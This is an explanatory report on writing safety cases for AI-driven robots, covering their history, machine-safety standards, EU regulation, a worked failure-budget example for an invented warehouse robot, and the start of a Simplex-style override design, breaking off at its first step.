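# Safety Cases for AI-Driven Robots and the Use of Simulation to Validate Them Before Deployment

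## What a safety case is and why AI-driven robots make one harder to write

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, and a regulator or independent assessor usually examines them. Robot builders adopted the method more recently. Their robots used to follow fixed programs behind fences, but some now work around people and act on the output of a trained AI model. Developers often test such robots in simulation, and if they rely on those tests in a safety case, they have to explain why the results should hold for the real robot.

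### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an item, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the facts to the claim. A case also rests on assumptions, which the argument needs but may not establish. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives an example from aviation. Engineers might show that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two, but the argument depends on the assumption that the aircraft has no other mode.

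A hypothetical robot arm welds car doors inside a locked fence. The claim in its safety case is that the arm will not injure a worker during normal production, and the argument for that claim has three steps.

1. The arm can injure only a person within its reach. The evidence is the manufacturer's drawing of the reach and a measurement on the installed arm.
2. Nobody can come within reach while the arm has power. The evidence is an inspection of the fence and a series of tests in which opening the gate cuts the power and the arm stops before anyone could walk up to it.
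3. So the arm cannot injure a worker, whatever motion its program commands. This assumes that nobody climbs the fence and that the arm never throws a part over it.

The words "whatever motion its program commands" let an assessor accept this case without reading the robot's code. But the case then depends almost entirely on the assumption about climbing, and people do climb fences. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the death of Kenji Urada at a Japanese plant in 1981. Unhooking the fence would have disconnected the robot's power, but Urada hopped over it and the arm crushed him. An inspector could have found the fence in perfect order that same morning. Urada was also a maintenance worker repairing the arm, so a claim about "normal production" would not have covered him.

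The wording of a claim matters as much as the evidence for it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses documents to define each term in the claim that an infusion pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The design file specifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and official guidance defines what is adequate. Even then, the argument is inductive, so good evidence makes the claim probable but does not prove it. Rushby adds that there is no generally accepted method for grading the strength of such an argument, so much depends on the assessor's judgement.

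### From nuclear plants to robots

Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, most of them British. The UK nuclear industry began writing them after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 then required plants to hold a licence, and Wilkinson (2002) notes in *Safety Cases* that an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British manufacturers that handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports on their sites.

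The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases, doing so after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators submit a safety case for each installation. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regulations requiring this took effect on 31 May 1993. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes the industry made after the disaster.

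Computers led engineers to add an explicit argument to safety cases. Early nuclear cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, the UK considered a type of American reactor that used computers for more functions, including emergency shutdown, and the engineers working on the case found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. Rushby writes that they responded by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. Diagram notations for such arguments followed in the 1990s.

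The operator writes the safety case because, according to Wilkinson, no one else knows the installation well enough. A regulator then challenges the case. This arrangement can fail badly. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hawkins links this finding to safety researcher Nancy Leveson's criticism that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to overlook signs that it isn't.

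Industrial robots came under machine standards instead. The main one, ISO 10218, covers both the robot and the complete installation around it. Safety cases reached robots largely through research on autonomous machines, including the work that produced AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS as a process with reusable argument patterns for safely integrating a trained component into an autonomous system.

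*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) presents a first attempt at a safety case for an autonomous robot on a British nuclear site. It concludes that the established ways of analysing hazards still apply when a robot has autonomy. It offers two methods, but the only one usable now gives up some of the benefits of autonomy. The other would let the autonomy itself form part of the safety function (a function whose failure can raise the risk of injury). For this second method, the paper outlines a possible route and acknowledges a gap. Regulators have not settled whether a case for an autonomous robot should differ from a traditional one. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop that put this question to regulatory and assurance bodies.

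### Taking away the cage

Robot makers now face commercial pressure to remove the fences around their robots. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, had to keep earlier models of its Digit robot behind physical barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled the Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes the company's chief business officer explaining that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each one needs a plexiglass enclosure. The new model uses sensors and AI software to detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down to avoid a collision.

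The argument about the welding arm fails for a machine of this kind. Step 1 still holds, although "within reach" now means anywhere the robot can travel. Step 2 is false, so step 3 no longer follows. The case also loses the phrase that made it easy, because whether anyone gets hurt now depends on exactly which motion the software commands. The case needs new steps to replace the fence, showing that the robot detects each person in time, that it then chooses a motion that avoids them, and that the motors and brakes carry out that motion.

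An assessor can at least read the code of a conventional program, but there is much less to read in a learned policy, which is a trained model that chooses the robot's actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a typical example, called a vision-language-action model. It takes in text, camera images and readings of the robot's joints, and outputs robot actions as numbers.

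Many such models learn by imitation. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the policy as a probability distribution π(*a* | *s*) over actions *a*, given a situation *s* made up of the instruction and the current sensor readings. Training adjusts this distribution until it resembles that of the actions human demonstrators took in similar situations. Nothing in that procedure rules out a dangerous action. The policy avoids people to the extent that the demonstrations happened to include people and the demonstrators avoided them.

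Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, ran a well-known policy called π0.5 on a benchmark for collision avoidance, and it avoided collisions in 23.1% of cases. Adding a separate filter that corrects unsafe motions raised the figure to 91.2%. These benchmark results are not rates for workers in a warehouse, but they do show that a policy's skill at its task implies little about whether it will avoid collisions. Google DeepMind says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its robot models stop work when they detect a person entering their area, but acknowledges that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

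### Perception, planning and control

The new steps in the argument follow the robot's operating cycle. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the robot's surroundings. In planning, the robot uses that estimate to choose an action. Control converts the choice into motor commands and corrects them as the robot moves, which changes what the sensors pick up next. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the surroundings keep changing while the robot computes, so a target that was correct when the robot chose it can be out of date by the time the arm gets there.

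Errors travel down this chain. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, so the planner might well have passed a test on its own with correct descriptions of the scene.

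That is a reason to want an argument covering the whole chain, from sensor to final movement. Engineers often call such an argument "end-to-end", but they also use the term for a policy in which a single trained model maps sensor input straight to action, with no separate stage for perception or planning. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, promises "end-to-end safety", meaning protection in several layers, from physical safeguards up to the model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) uses the term for the policy when it concludes that industry cannot deploy these models as "unconstrained end-to-end controllers".

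A safety case is harder to write for a robot that runs an end-to-end policy, a single model that turns images into motion. In a robot with separate stages, a tester can check the perception output to see whether it has detected a person two metres ahead. An end-to-end policy need not produce any such output, so the tester has to judge the images and the resulting motion together.

### Where classical arguments give way

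Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases are strong because the systems they cover are predictable. Engineers build the system to a specification, the same input gives the same output, and once testing is complete, the case stays valid until someone changes the design. Trained models undermine each of these conditions.

The specification for the gate on the welding cell is a single rule that the power goes off when the gate opens. For a robot that works among people, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes requirements scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken human expectations. A robot should keep away from people, but it may also have to hand one of them a box. If nobody has written down what correct behaviour is, a tester cannot mark a test as passed. Safety is easier to specify than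 usefulness, since engineers can state a minimum distance exactly even where they cannot define "tidy the shelf". But the robot still has to recognise a person before it can keep its distance, and no specification lists every appearance a person can have.

Trained models also tend to fail on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data. Google DeepMind lists weak performance on out-of-distribution tasks as a known limitation of its on-device model. An average success rate can hide these failures. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a worker kneeling behind a pallet, and a model misses every such worker. A test of 1,000 random encounters has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of including no kneeling worker, in which case the model could score perfectly. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting conflict between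 probabilistic AI perception and the deterministic behaviour that industrial standards require.

Retraining also makes a safety case harder to write. Parada reports that the on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's results for one such robot show that success rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the amount of training data per task increased. A model whose behaviour can change so much in a few hours may also respond differently to situations it handled safely in earlier tests. *Embodied AI* (2025) names continuous learning, together with high autonomy, as a challenge to existing methods of safety testing. An owner can avoid the problem by freezing the model, but must then go without improvements or repeat tests for each new version. Lee and colleagues add that some owners cannot freeze the model, because a supplier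 controls it and may update it without notice.

### Kinds of simulator

All this pushes developers to run very large numbers of tests, many of them in rare and dangerous situations. Gao and colleagues observe that real trials use up time, equipment and human effort, and that a failure can damage things. Nobody can ethically stage thousands of near-collisions with a real worker. These limits make simulators appealing, which come in several kinds.

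- A physics engine computes motion, contact and friction from equations and a description of the robot's shape and mass.
- A reconstructed scene is a digital copy of a real place, which software builds from recorded camera or laser data and can show from new viewpoints.
- A world model is a trained model that predicts future observations from the robot's actions.
- Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the robot's real computer to simulated surroundings, so that the real software runs on the real processor while the sensor signals are artificial.

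Developers can combine them, for instance by placing a robot simulated by a physics engine inside a reconstructed warehouse. A physics engine is only as good as the friction values and masses entered into it. A world model is trained on data, so it can go wrong on inputs unlike that data, which are often the situations a tester most wants to try.

### An illustrative warehouse robot

The robot in this example is invented to illustrate calculations. It has wheels and one arm, and it picks goods from warehouse shelves and carries them to a packing station. It moves at 1.5 metres per second, about a brisk walk, and shares the aisles with workers, with no fence separating them. A learned policy chooses its actions based on camera images and written instructions.

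The robot has 10 encounters an hour, where an encounter is an occasion when it would hit a person unless it slowed, stopped or steered away. For example, a worker might step out from behind a rack or bend down in its path. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot moves another 15 centimetres towards that person for every tenth of a second it takes to react.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) observe in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts correctly 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. If the illustrative robot handled 99% of its encounters correctly, it would strike someone on average once every 10 hours of operation, which is thousands of times too often to meet any target a machine-safety standard would set.

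## Setting the claim, the operating limits and the target failure rate

A safety case starts with a description of where and how the robot will work, followed by a search for what could hurt someone there, so that the claim covers repair work like Kenji Urada's as well as normal production. The designers remove the dangers they can before anyone sets a failure rate for the protection that remains. For the illustrative warehouse robot, the finished claim might be that it strikes a person at most once in a million hours of operation within its operating domain.

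### The operating domain

The operating domain consists of the places, speeds, loads, people and conditions that the safety claim covers. Writing it down is a legal duty in the European Union, where *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a manufacturer to begin its risk assessment by determining the limits of the machine. These include reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour, such as climbing over a fence to save time. The regulation also counts anyone who cleans, repairs or moves a machine as an operator, so the manufacturer must assess those tasks as well as production.

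The operating domain of the illustrative robot might have these limits, all of them invented:

- The robot works indoors, in aisles at least 2.5 metres wide, on dry and level concrete, in light of at least 100 lux.
- It travels at up to 1.5 metres per second and carries up to 15 kilograms.
- The people around it are trained workers and the visitors they escort. They may kneel, crouch or carry boxes that hide part of their bodies.
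- It has at most 10 encounters an hour on average, and no forklift uses an aisle while the robot is in it.
- The claim covers picking, carrying, charging, cleaning, repair and restarting after a stop.

Standards have operating limits too. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, a working draft, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. It does not cover explosive atmospheres or loads such as molten metal, and it covers use in freezers only within the manufacturer's specification. A grocery warehouse with a frozen-food aisle would need to check that specification before relying on the standard.

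A narrow domain makes the claim easier to support, but every limit is an assumption that somebody has to keep true. The building fixes the width of the aisles, and a site rule can keep forklifts out. A runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the safety case's assumptions still hold, can measure the light and stop the robot if it gets too dark. A dry floor is harder to guarantee, because a spilled drink lengthens the braking distance and the robot may have no way to notice it. If nobody can enforce a limit, developers should remove it and show that the robot can cope without it, in this case by stopping in time on a wet floor.

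### Finding the hazards

ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. The Machinery Regulation requires much the same procedure:

1. Determine the limits of the machine.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability.
4. Evaluate whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk, then go through the steps again, because a new guard or a new stop function can bring hazards of its own.

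For the illustrative robot, one entry might describe the arm pinning a worker's hand against a shelf. The injury could be a fracture, and workers reach into the same shelves all day, so the risk needs reducing. Other entries would cover a collision with the moving base, a dropped box, a battery fire and something falling on somebody's foot during repair. The hazards may also change as a trained model learns. The European Union's regulation requires the assessment to include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of such a machine. ISO has published a report on machine learning under ISO 12100, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists it as ISO/TR 22100-5.

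A hazard list built from moving parts, heat and gravity works well for a press or a saw, but it can miss accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. The self-driving taxi that pulled over while dragging a pedestrian is a partial example. Nancy Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for such cases. It treats an accident as a failure to control the system adequately rather than only as a broken part.

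An STPA analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing who or what sends each command, who or what receives it, and what feedback comes back. For the illustrative robot, the structure includes the learned policy, the motors, the workers, the supervisor and the warehouse software that assigns jobs. Next, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. The table shows the four standard possibilities for the command to stop for a person.

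| How the command can be unsafe | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The robot drives on towards a worker kneeling behind a pallet |
| It causes harm when given | The robot brakes hard and its load slides off onto the worker |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The wheels stop in time, but the arm goes on reaching for another half second |
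| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot moves off while the worker is still reaching underneath it |

In the last step, the analyst looks for causes. The robot might move off too soon because the worker's hand is below the camera's view and the aisle appears empty. Or the warehouse software might have sent a new job because it treats any stopped robot as free. No part has broken in either case, so testing the brakes would not reveal the problem.

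STPA gives no probabilities, so the manufacturer cannot use it to determine how reliable the stop command has to be. It also depends on a complete diagram. If the analyst forgets to show that the warehouse software can restart a robot, they will miss the accident that follows. A manufacturer can sensibly use STPA to extend the hazard list and then estimate the risks with ISO 12100.

### Reducing the risk by design

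Under both ISO 12100 and the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer first removes or reduces hazards through design, then adds guards and protective devices, and finally warns users about any remaining risks. Emergency stop buttons come late in this order, and the regulation allows them only as a backup to other safeguards.

The obvious first change to the illustrative robot is to lower its speed. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 1.5 to 1.0 metres per second would cut the energy of a collision by 56%. The designers could also limit the arm's force, round its edges and keep its elbow from swinging outside the width of the base. The warehouse could reduce the number of encounters by making its aisles one-way or by scheduling hand picking and robot work at different times.

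These measures help a safety case for a learned policy because they don't depend on the robot recognising anyone. An arm that is too weak to break a finger can't break one when the policy makes a mistake. The measures also cost money, usually by making the robot slower or less useful, which limits how far a manufacturer will take them. The illustrative robot keeps its speed of 1.5 metres per second and its 10 encounters an hour, so it needs something to stop it.

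### Performance levels and SIL grades

The illustrative robot has several safety functions, including stopping when a person comes too close, limiting its speed, holding its load during a power cut and staying still until a restart is safe. Each needs a reliability target. In ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, this target is a performance level (PL) from a to e.

Under the standard, the assessor chooses the level by asking whether the injury would be serious, whether people are exposed often, and whether they could avoid the danger once it arises. Serious injury and frequent exposure lead to PL d if avoidance is possible and to PL e if it is scarcely possible. An assessor might dispute the third answer for the illustrative robot, because it moves slowly enough, at walking pace, for a worker to step aside, but not if their back is turned. The count of 10 encounters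 an hour already leaves out people who get out of the way unaided, so the manufacturer must not claim credit for them again here.

Engineers outside machinery more often use safety integrity levels (SIL), which come from the general standard IEC 61508. IEC 62061 applies them to machines. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on keeping compliance evidence up to date, cites the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 and the 2021 edition of IEC 62061, which was amended in 2024. The two scales correspond as follows.

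| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 to 10^-4 | a | none |
| 3 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 | b | 1 |
| 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-6 | c | 1 |
| 10^-7 to 10^-6 | d | 2 |
| 10^-8 to 10^-7 | e | 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, from 10^-9 to 10^-8, which machine builders do not use. PL d and SIL 2 are usually expected of robots near people. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* names both as benchmarks for collaborative robots. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that an earlier model of Digit had a safety controller with functions at PL d.

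Engineers calculate these rates from the parts. If a relay fails dangerously on average once in 30 years of continuous use, its rate is 1 / (30 × 8,760), or 3.8 × 10^-6 per hour, which falls in the range for PL b. To reach PL d, they typically install two channels that can each stop the robot and have the electronics check both for faults.

A SIL can also describe a function that is rarely needed, such as a fire shutdown. The grade then gives the probability that the function fails each time it is needed, which for SIL 2 is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If a buyer mistakenly applied this scale to the stop function of the illustrative robot, which has 10 encounters an hour, a SIL 2 grade would allow the robot to hit someone every 10 to 100 hours.

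### Errors that the grades leave out

The failure rates in the table cover random hardware faults, such as a relay welding shut or a memory chip losing a bit. Nobody can predict when such a fault will occur, but engineers can estimate how often it will from experience with similar parts. A design error, such as a mistake in a program, instead causes a failure every time the triggering conditions occur, however new the computer is. Engineers therefore have no hourly rate for mistakes in ordinary safety software. They control these mistakes with written requirements, reviews and tests that get stricter at higher levels.

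A trained model's errors resemble design errors. If a frozen model misses a worker kneeling behind a pallet, it will miss that worker again whenever the camera delivers the same image, even if the processor running it has no fault. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully claim PL d for the computer running a person detector that misses 1 person in 100. Review, the usual remedy for design errors in software, also works less well here because a trained model has no written rules to check.

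ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, explains that a model trained on more and more ordinary examples can drift away from rare but real behaviour. The report's guidance is not binding. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The report sorts AI by technology class, which reflects how far existing safety standards can apply to it, and by usage level, which reflects how much safety depends on it. At level A1, the AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system. At level D, it has no effect on the safety function because the design keeps the two sufficiently separate. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the levels to a hydrogen system, which is at level D because its model only informs the operators about a leak and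 a conventional controller handles the emergency shutdown. A neural network that decides when the warehouse robot must stop for a person would be at A1. The learned policy that picks the goods could come close to D if something else can always stop it.

A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Users will apply it together with the existing safety standards, so PL and SIL grades will remain. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, from the Serbian standards institute, lists the third part, a set of worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.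 The hydrogen paper still described the specification as under development in October.

### A failure budget for the warehouse robot

Suppose the manufacturer of the illustrative robot allows 10^-6 missed encounters per hour, where a missed encounter is one in which the robot hits the person. This budget is at the upper end of the range for PL d, but it covers more than a performance level does, because it includes every cause of a collision, such as errors of the trained model, late planning and worn brakes. A stop circuit that only just met PL d would use up the whole budget by itself, because at 10 encounters an hour a failed stop circuit leads to a collision within minutes.

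The calculation is short:

- 10^-6 misses per hour divided by 10 encounters per hour gives 10^-7 misses per encounter. The robot may fail in 1 encounter out of 10 million.
- A fleet of 500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, runs for 2 million hours a year.
- 2 million hours at 10^-6 misses per hour gives two misses a year.

The allowed miss rate per encounter depends on the operating domain. In a busier warehouse with 50 encounters an hour, the same robot could miss only 1 in 50 million, so the claim should include the limit on encounters per hour, and somebody has to check that the limit is kept. It is harder to establish whether any amount of testing can demonstrate a figure like 1 in 10 million.

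Whether two people hit per year sounds acceptable may depend on whether you operate one warehouse or manufacture the whole fleet. One robot would hit someone once in 250 years on average. The operator of a warehouse with 10 robots would expect a collision every 25 years and might well never see one. The manufacturer, with all 500, has an 86% chance of at least one in any given year (1 − e^-2, if misses occur independently). Performance levels apply to a single machine, regardless of fleet size. If the manufacturer sold 50,000 robots that each met the same target at the same failure rate, it should expect 200 people to be hit each year.

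The figure can also be judged by individual risk. If 2,000 workers share their aisles with the 500 robots, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit in a year. If 1 hit in 50 were fatal, also an invented number, a worker's annual risk of death from the robots would be 1 in 50,000. The British regulator HSE has long treated 1 in 1,000 a year as the most a worker should have to tolerate and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further attention. The risk from the robots falls between these limits, where British practice is to reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

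On that approach, 10^-6 is a ceiling, and a manufacturer that meets it must still take a cheap precaution that would prevent one of the two collisions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to minimise all relevant risks, but it allows for the possibility that the state of the art will prevent them from meeting every objective in full, and it sets no acceptable number of injuries. The manufacturer evaluates the risk and declares conformity "under the sole responsibility of the manufacturer", even when an outside body has examined the design. The employer then decides whether to use the robot around its staff.

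The workers carry the risk and have the least say in this arrangement. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague. Ståhl and Romani want workers and their safety representatives to know that such a system has passed proper tests, and to be able to trace why it failed. A manufacturer could help by publishing its target failure rate as collisions per year across the fleet, a figure that people without safety training can debate.

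### Standards for robots

No single standard fully covers the illustrative robot. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies to the arm, but the MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, notes in a call for comments that it does not address the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, so it would apply to the base if the robot counts as a truck. ISO's working draft for industrial mobile robots would cover some machines that do not count as trucks, but it leaves trucks under ISO 3691-4. Until that draft becomes a standard, the manufacturer has to assess for itself what happens when an arm reaches out from a moving base.

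The gap in standards is bigger for robots that must balance. Cutting the power makes a warehouse arm safe but makes a humanoid fall over. According to heise, Agility dealt with this by keeping Digit's motors powered after someone presses the emergency stop, until the robot has come to rest without falling. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed the proposed standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company in the working group. That would put publication around mid-2028. Companies are already deploying balancing robots, so they have to write their first safety cases without the finished standard.

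ISO also has a working draft of requirements common to service and industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. China is moving faster on humanoids and intends to make some of its rules binding. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported in August that the industry ministry wanted at least 100 standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reported that on 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start these projects, so manufacturers have no requirements to comply with yet.

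Two American documents address AI more directly, and both are voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires them. UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, and its central requirement is a safety case. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, cites its third edition. UL Solutions presents UL 4600 mainly as a tool for self-driving vehicles, although the standard's title is broad enough to include a warehouse robot. The company promotes UL 3115 for robots and certifies AI-based products under it after examining technical, ethical and governance matters.

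### European law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and until then manufacturers follow a directive from 2006. The regulation has specific rules for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, these are among the six categories for which a third party must assess conformity. If a self-evolving system is built into a robot, this requirement covers only that system.

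The scope of this category is uncertain because the European Union did not define "self-evolving" in the regulation. The term could cover only models that keep learning after delivery, or any model that acquired its behaviour through training. On the narrower reading, a frozen network that detects people would fall outside this category, but it would then fall under the one for devices designed to detect the presence of persons. Manufacturers may assess those devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that no such standards yet address AI under this regulation. A manufacturer with a trained person detector would therefore be unwise to plan on self-assessment.

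The regulation also requires a learning machine's control system to keep it from acting outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. Some of these rules resemble parts of a safety case. For instance, a movement space is part of an operating domain.

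The EU's AI Act was also going to apply its requirements for high-risk systems to such machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different part of the Act's annex, so only a handful of the Act's provisions still apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, an amendment reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lets manufacturers rely on standards written for the AI Act.

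DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the change on behalf of the technology industry, estimating that it would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. Ståhl and Romani object that it leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. But the same law postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in all regulated products to August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait anyway. Their stronger objection is that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry the requirements across.

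The Omnibus also left the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act with different definitions of a safety component. In the Machinery Regulation, it is a component designed to fulfil a safety function and sold separately. In the amended AI Act, it can also be a component whose malfunction endangers people. A learned policy meant only for picking goods doesn't meet the first definition but might meet the second, since a malfunction could swing the arm into someone. However, under the European Union's explanatory text, AI that solely provides automation or convenience has no safety function. A manufacturer that builds a separate safety channel to override the policy is in a better position under either definition.

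### Where the rules call for a safety case or allow simulation

Of these documents, only UL 4600 requires a safety case. The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closest among the others. It requires a technical file with the risk assessment, the protective measure for each requirement, the remaining risks and the test results. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe the system's limitations and how the manufacturer tested and validated it. The file therefore contains most of the evidence in a safety case, but the regulation does not require an argument connecting that evidence to a claim, so a manufacturer does not have to explain why its testing is sufficient.

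| Document | Status in December 2026 | Safety case | Simulation as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 | Not required | Verification relies mainly on inspection, measurement, practical tests and document review |
| ISO 3691-4 | Published | Not required | Tests of person detection use physical test pieces |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft at last listing, June 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
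| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, guidance only | Not required | Discusses virtual and physical testing separately |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Undecided | Undecided |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, voluntary | Required | Allowed, if the case justifies trusting the simulator |
| UL 3115 | In use, voluntary | Not its main purpose | No specific role that UL Solutions describes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Technical file instead | Allowed in the file, with no criteria for its quality |
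| EU AI Act | Requirements for machinery due by 2 August 2028 | Not required | No rule for machinery yet |

The Machinery Regulation lets a manufacturer include design calculations and tests in its technical file, and does not exclude simulated ones. But when an outside body carries out a type examination, one of the routes to approval, it must examine a physical specimen as well as the documents. Simulation can therefore supply part of the evidence for a robot sold in Europe, but the manufacturer must work out for itself how to convince an assessor that the simulation is credible.

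## Choosing which parts of the robot must be trusted

The failure budget for the example warehouse robot allows it to hit a person once in 10 million encounters. The manufacturer has to decide which parts of the robot to rely on to meet that limit. The manufacturer could rely on the learned policy alone and argue that it avoids people well enough. Or it could add a safety channel, meaning separate hardware and software that can override the policy, and argue that the channel prevents a collision whatever the policy does.

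An assessor has to trust every part whose failure could make the claim false. If the claim depends on the learned policy, those parts include the trained model, the cameras and the computer that runs them, and each retrained version needs new evidence. A safety channel can be much smaller and can stay the same when the policy changes. If the claim depends on that channel instead, the argument holds "whatever motion its program commands", as it did in the welding arm's safety case, which made that case easy to accept.

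The choice also affects what a simulator has to reproduce accurately. To test a policy that steers by camera, developers need simulated images realistic enough that the policy reacts as it would in the warehouse. They mainly need correct distances, delays and friction to test a channel made of a laser scanner and brakes, and they can measure these on the real robot.

The policy can steer around a worker long before a simple channel would react, so a manufacturer might hope to claim credit for both. Their miss rates can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. In that case, a policy that misses 1 encounter in 100 and a channel that misses 1 in 100,000 would both miss the same encounter 1 time in 10 million, which is the whole budget. But suppose they share a camera, and all of the channel's misses happen when sunlight dazzles it. If the policy misses the same people, the robot hits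 someone in 1 encounter out of 100,000, or 100 times the budget. A cautious manufacturer therefore gives the policy no credit and requires the channel to meet the budget alone.

### How an override works

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known override design, Simplex, in the 1990s. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple fallback that engineers can verify, and a monitor decides which of the two commands the machine. On the illustrative robot, with invented figures, it could work like this:

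1. The monitor receives the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest object ahead, which the channel's own laser scanner measures. It does not use the policy's camera images or instructions.
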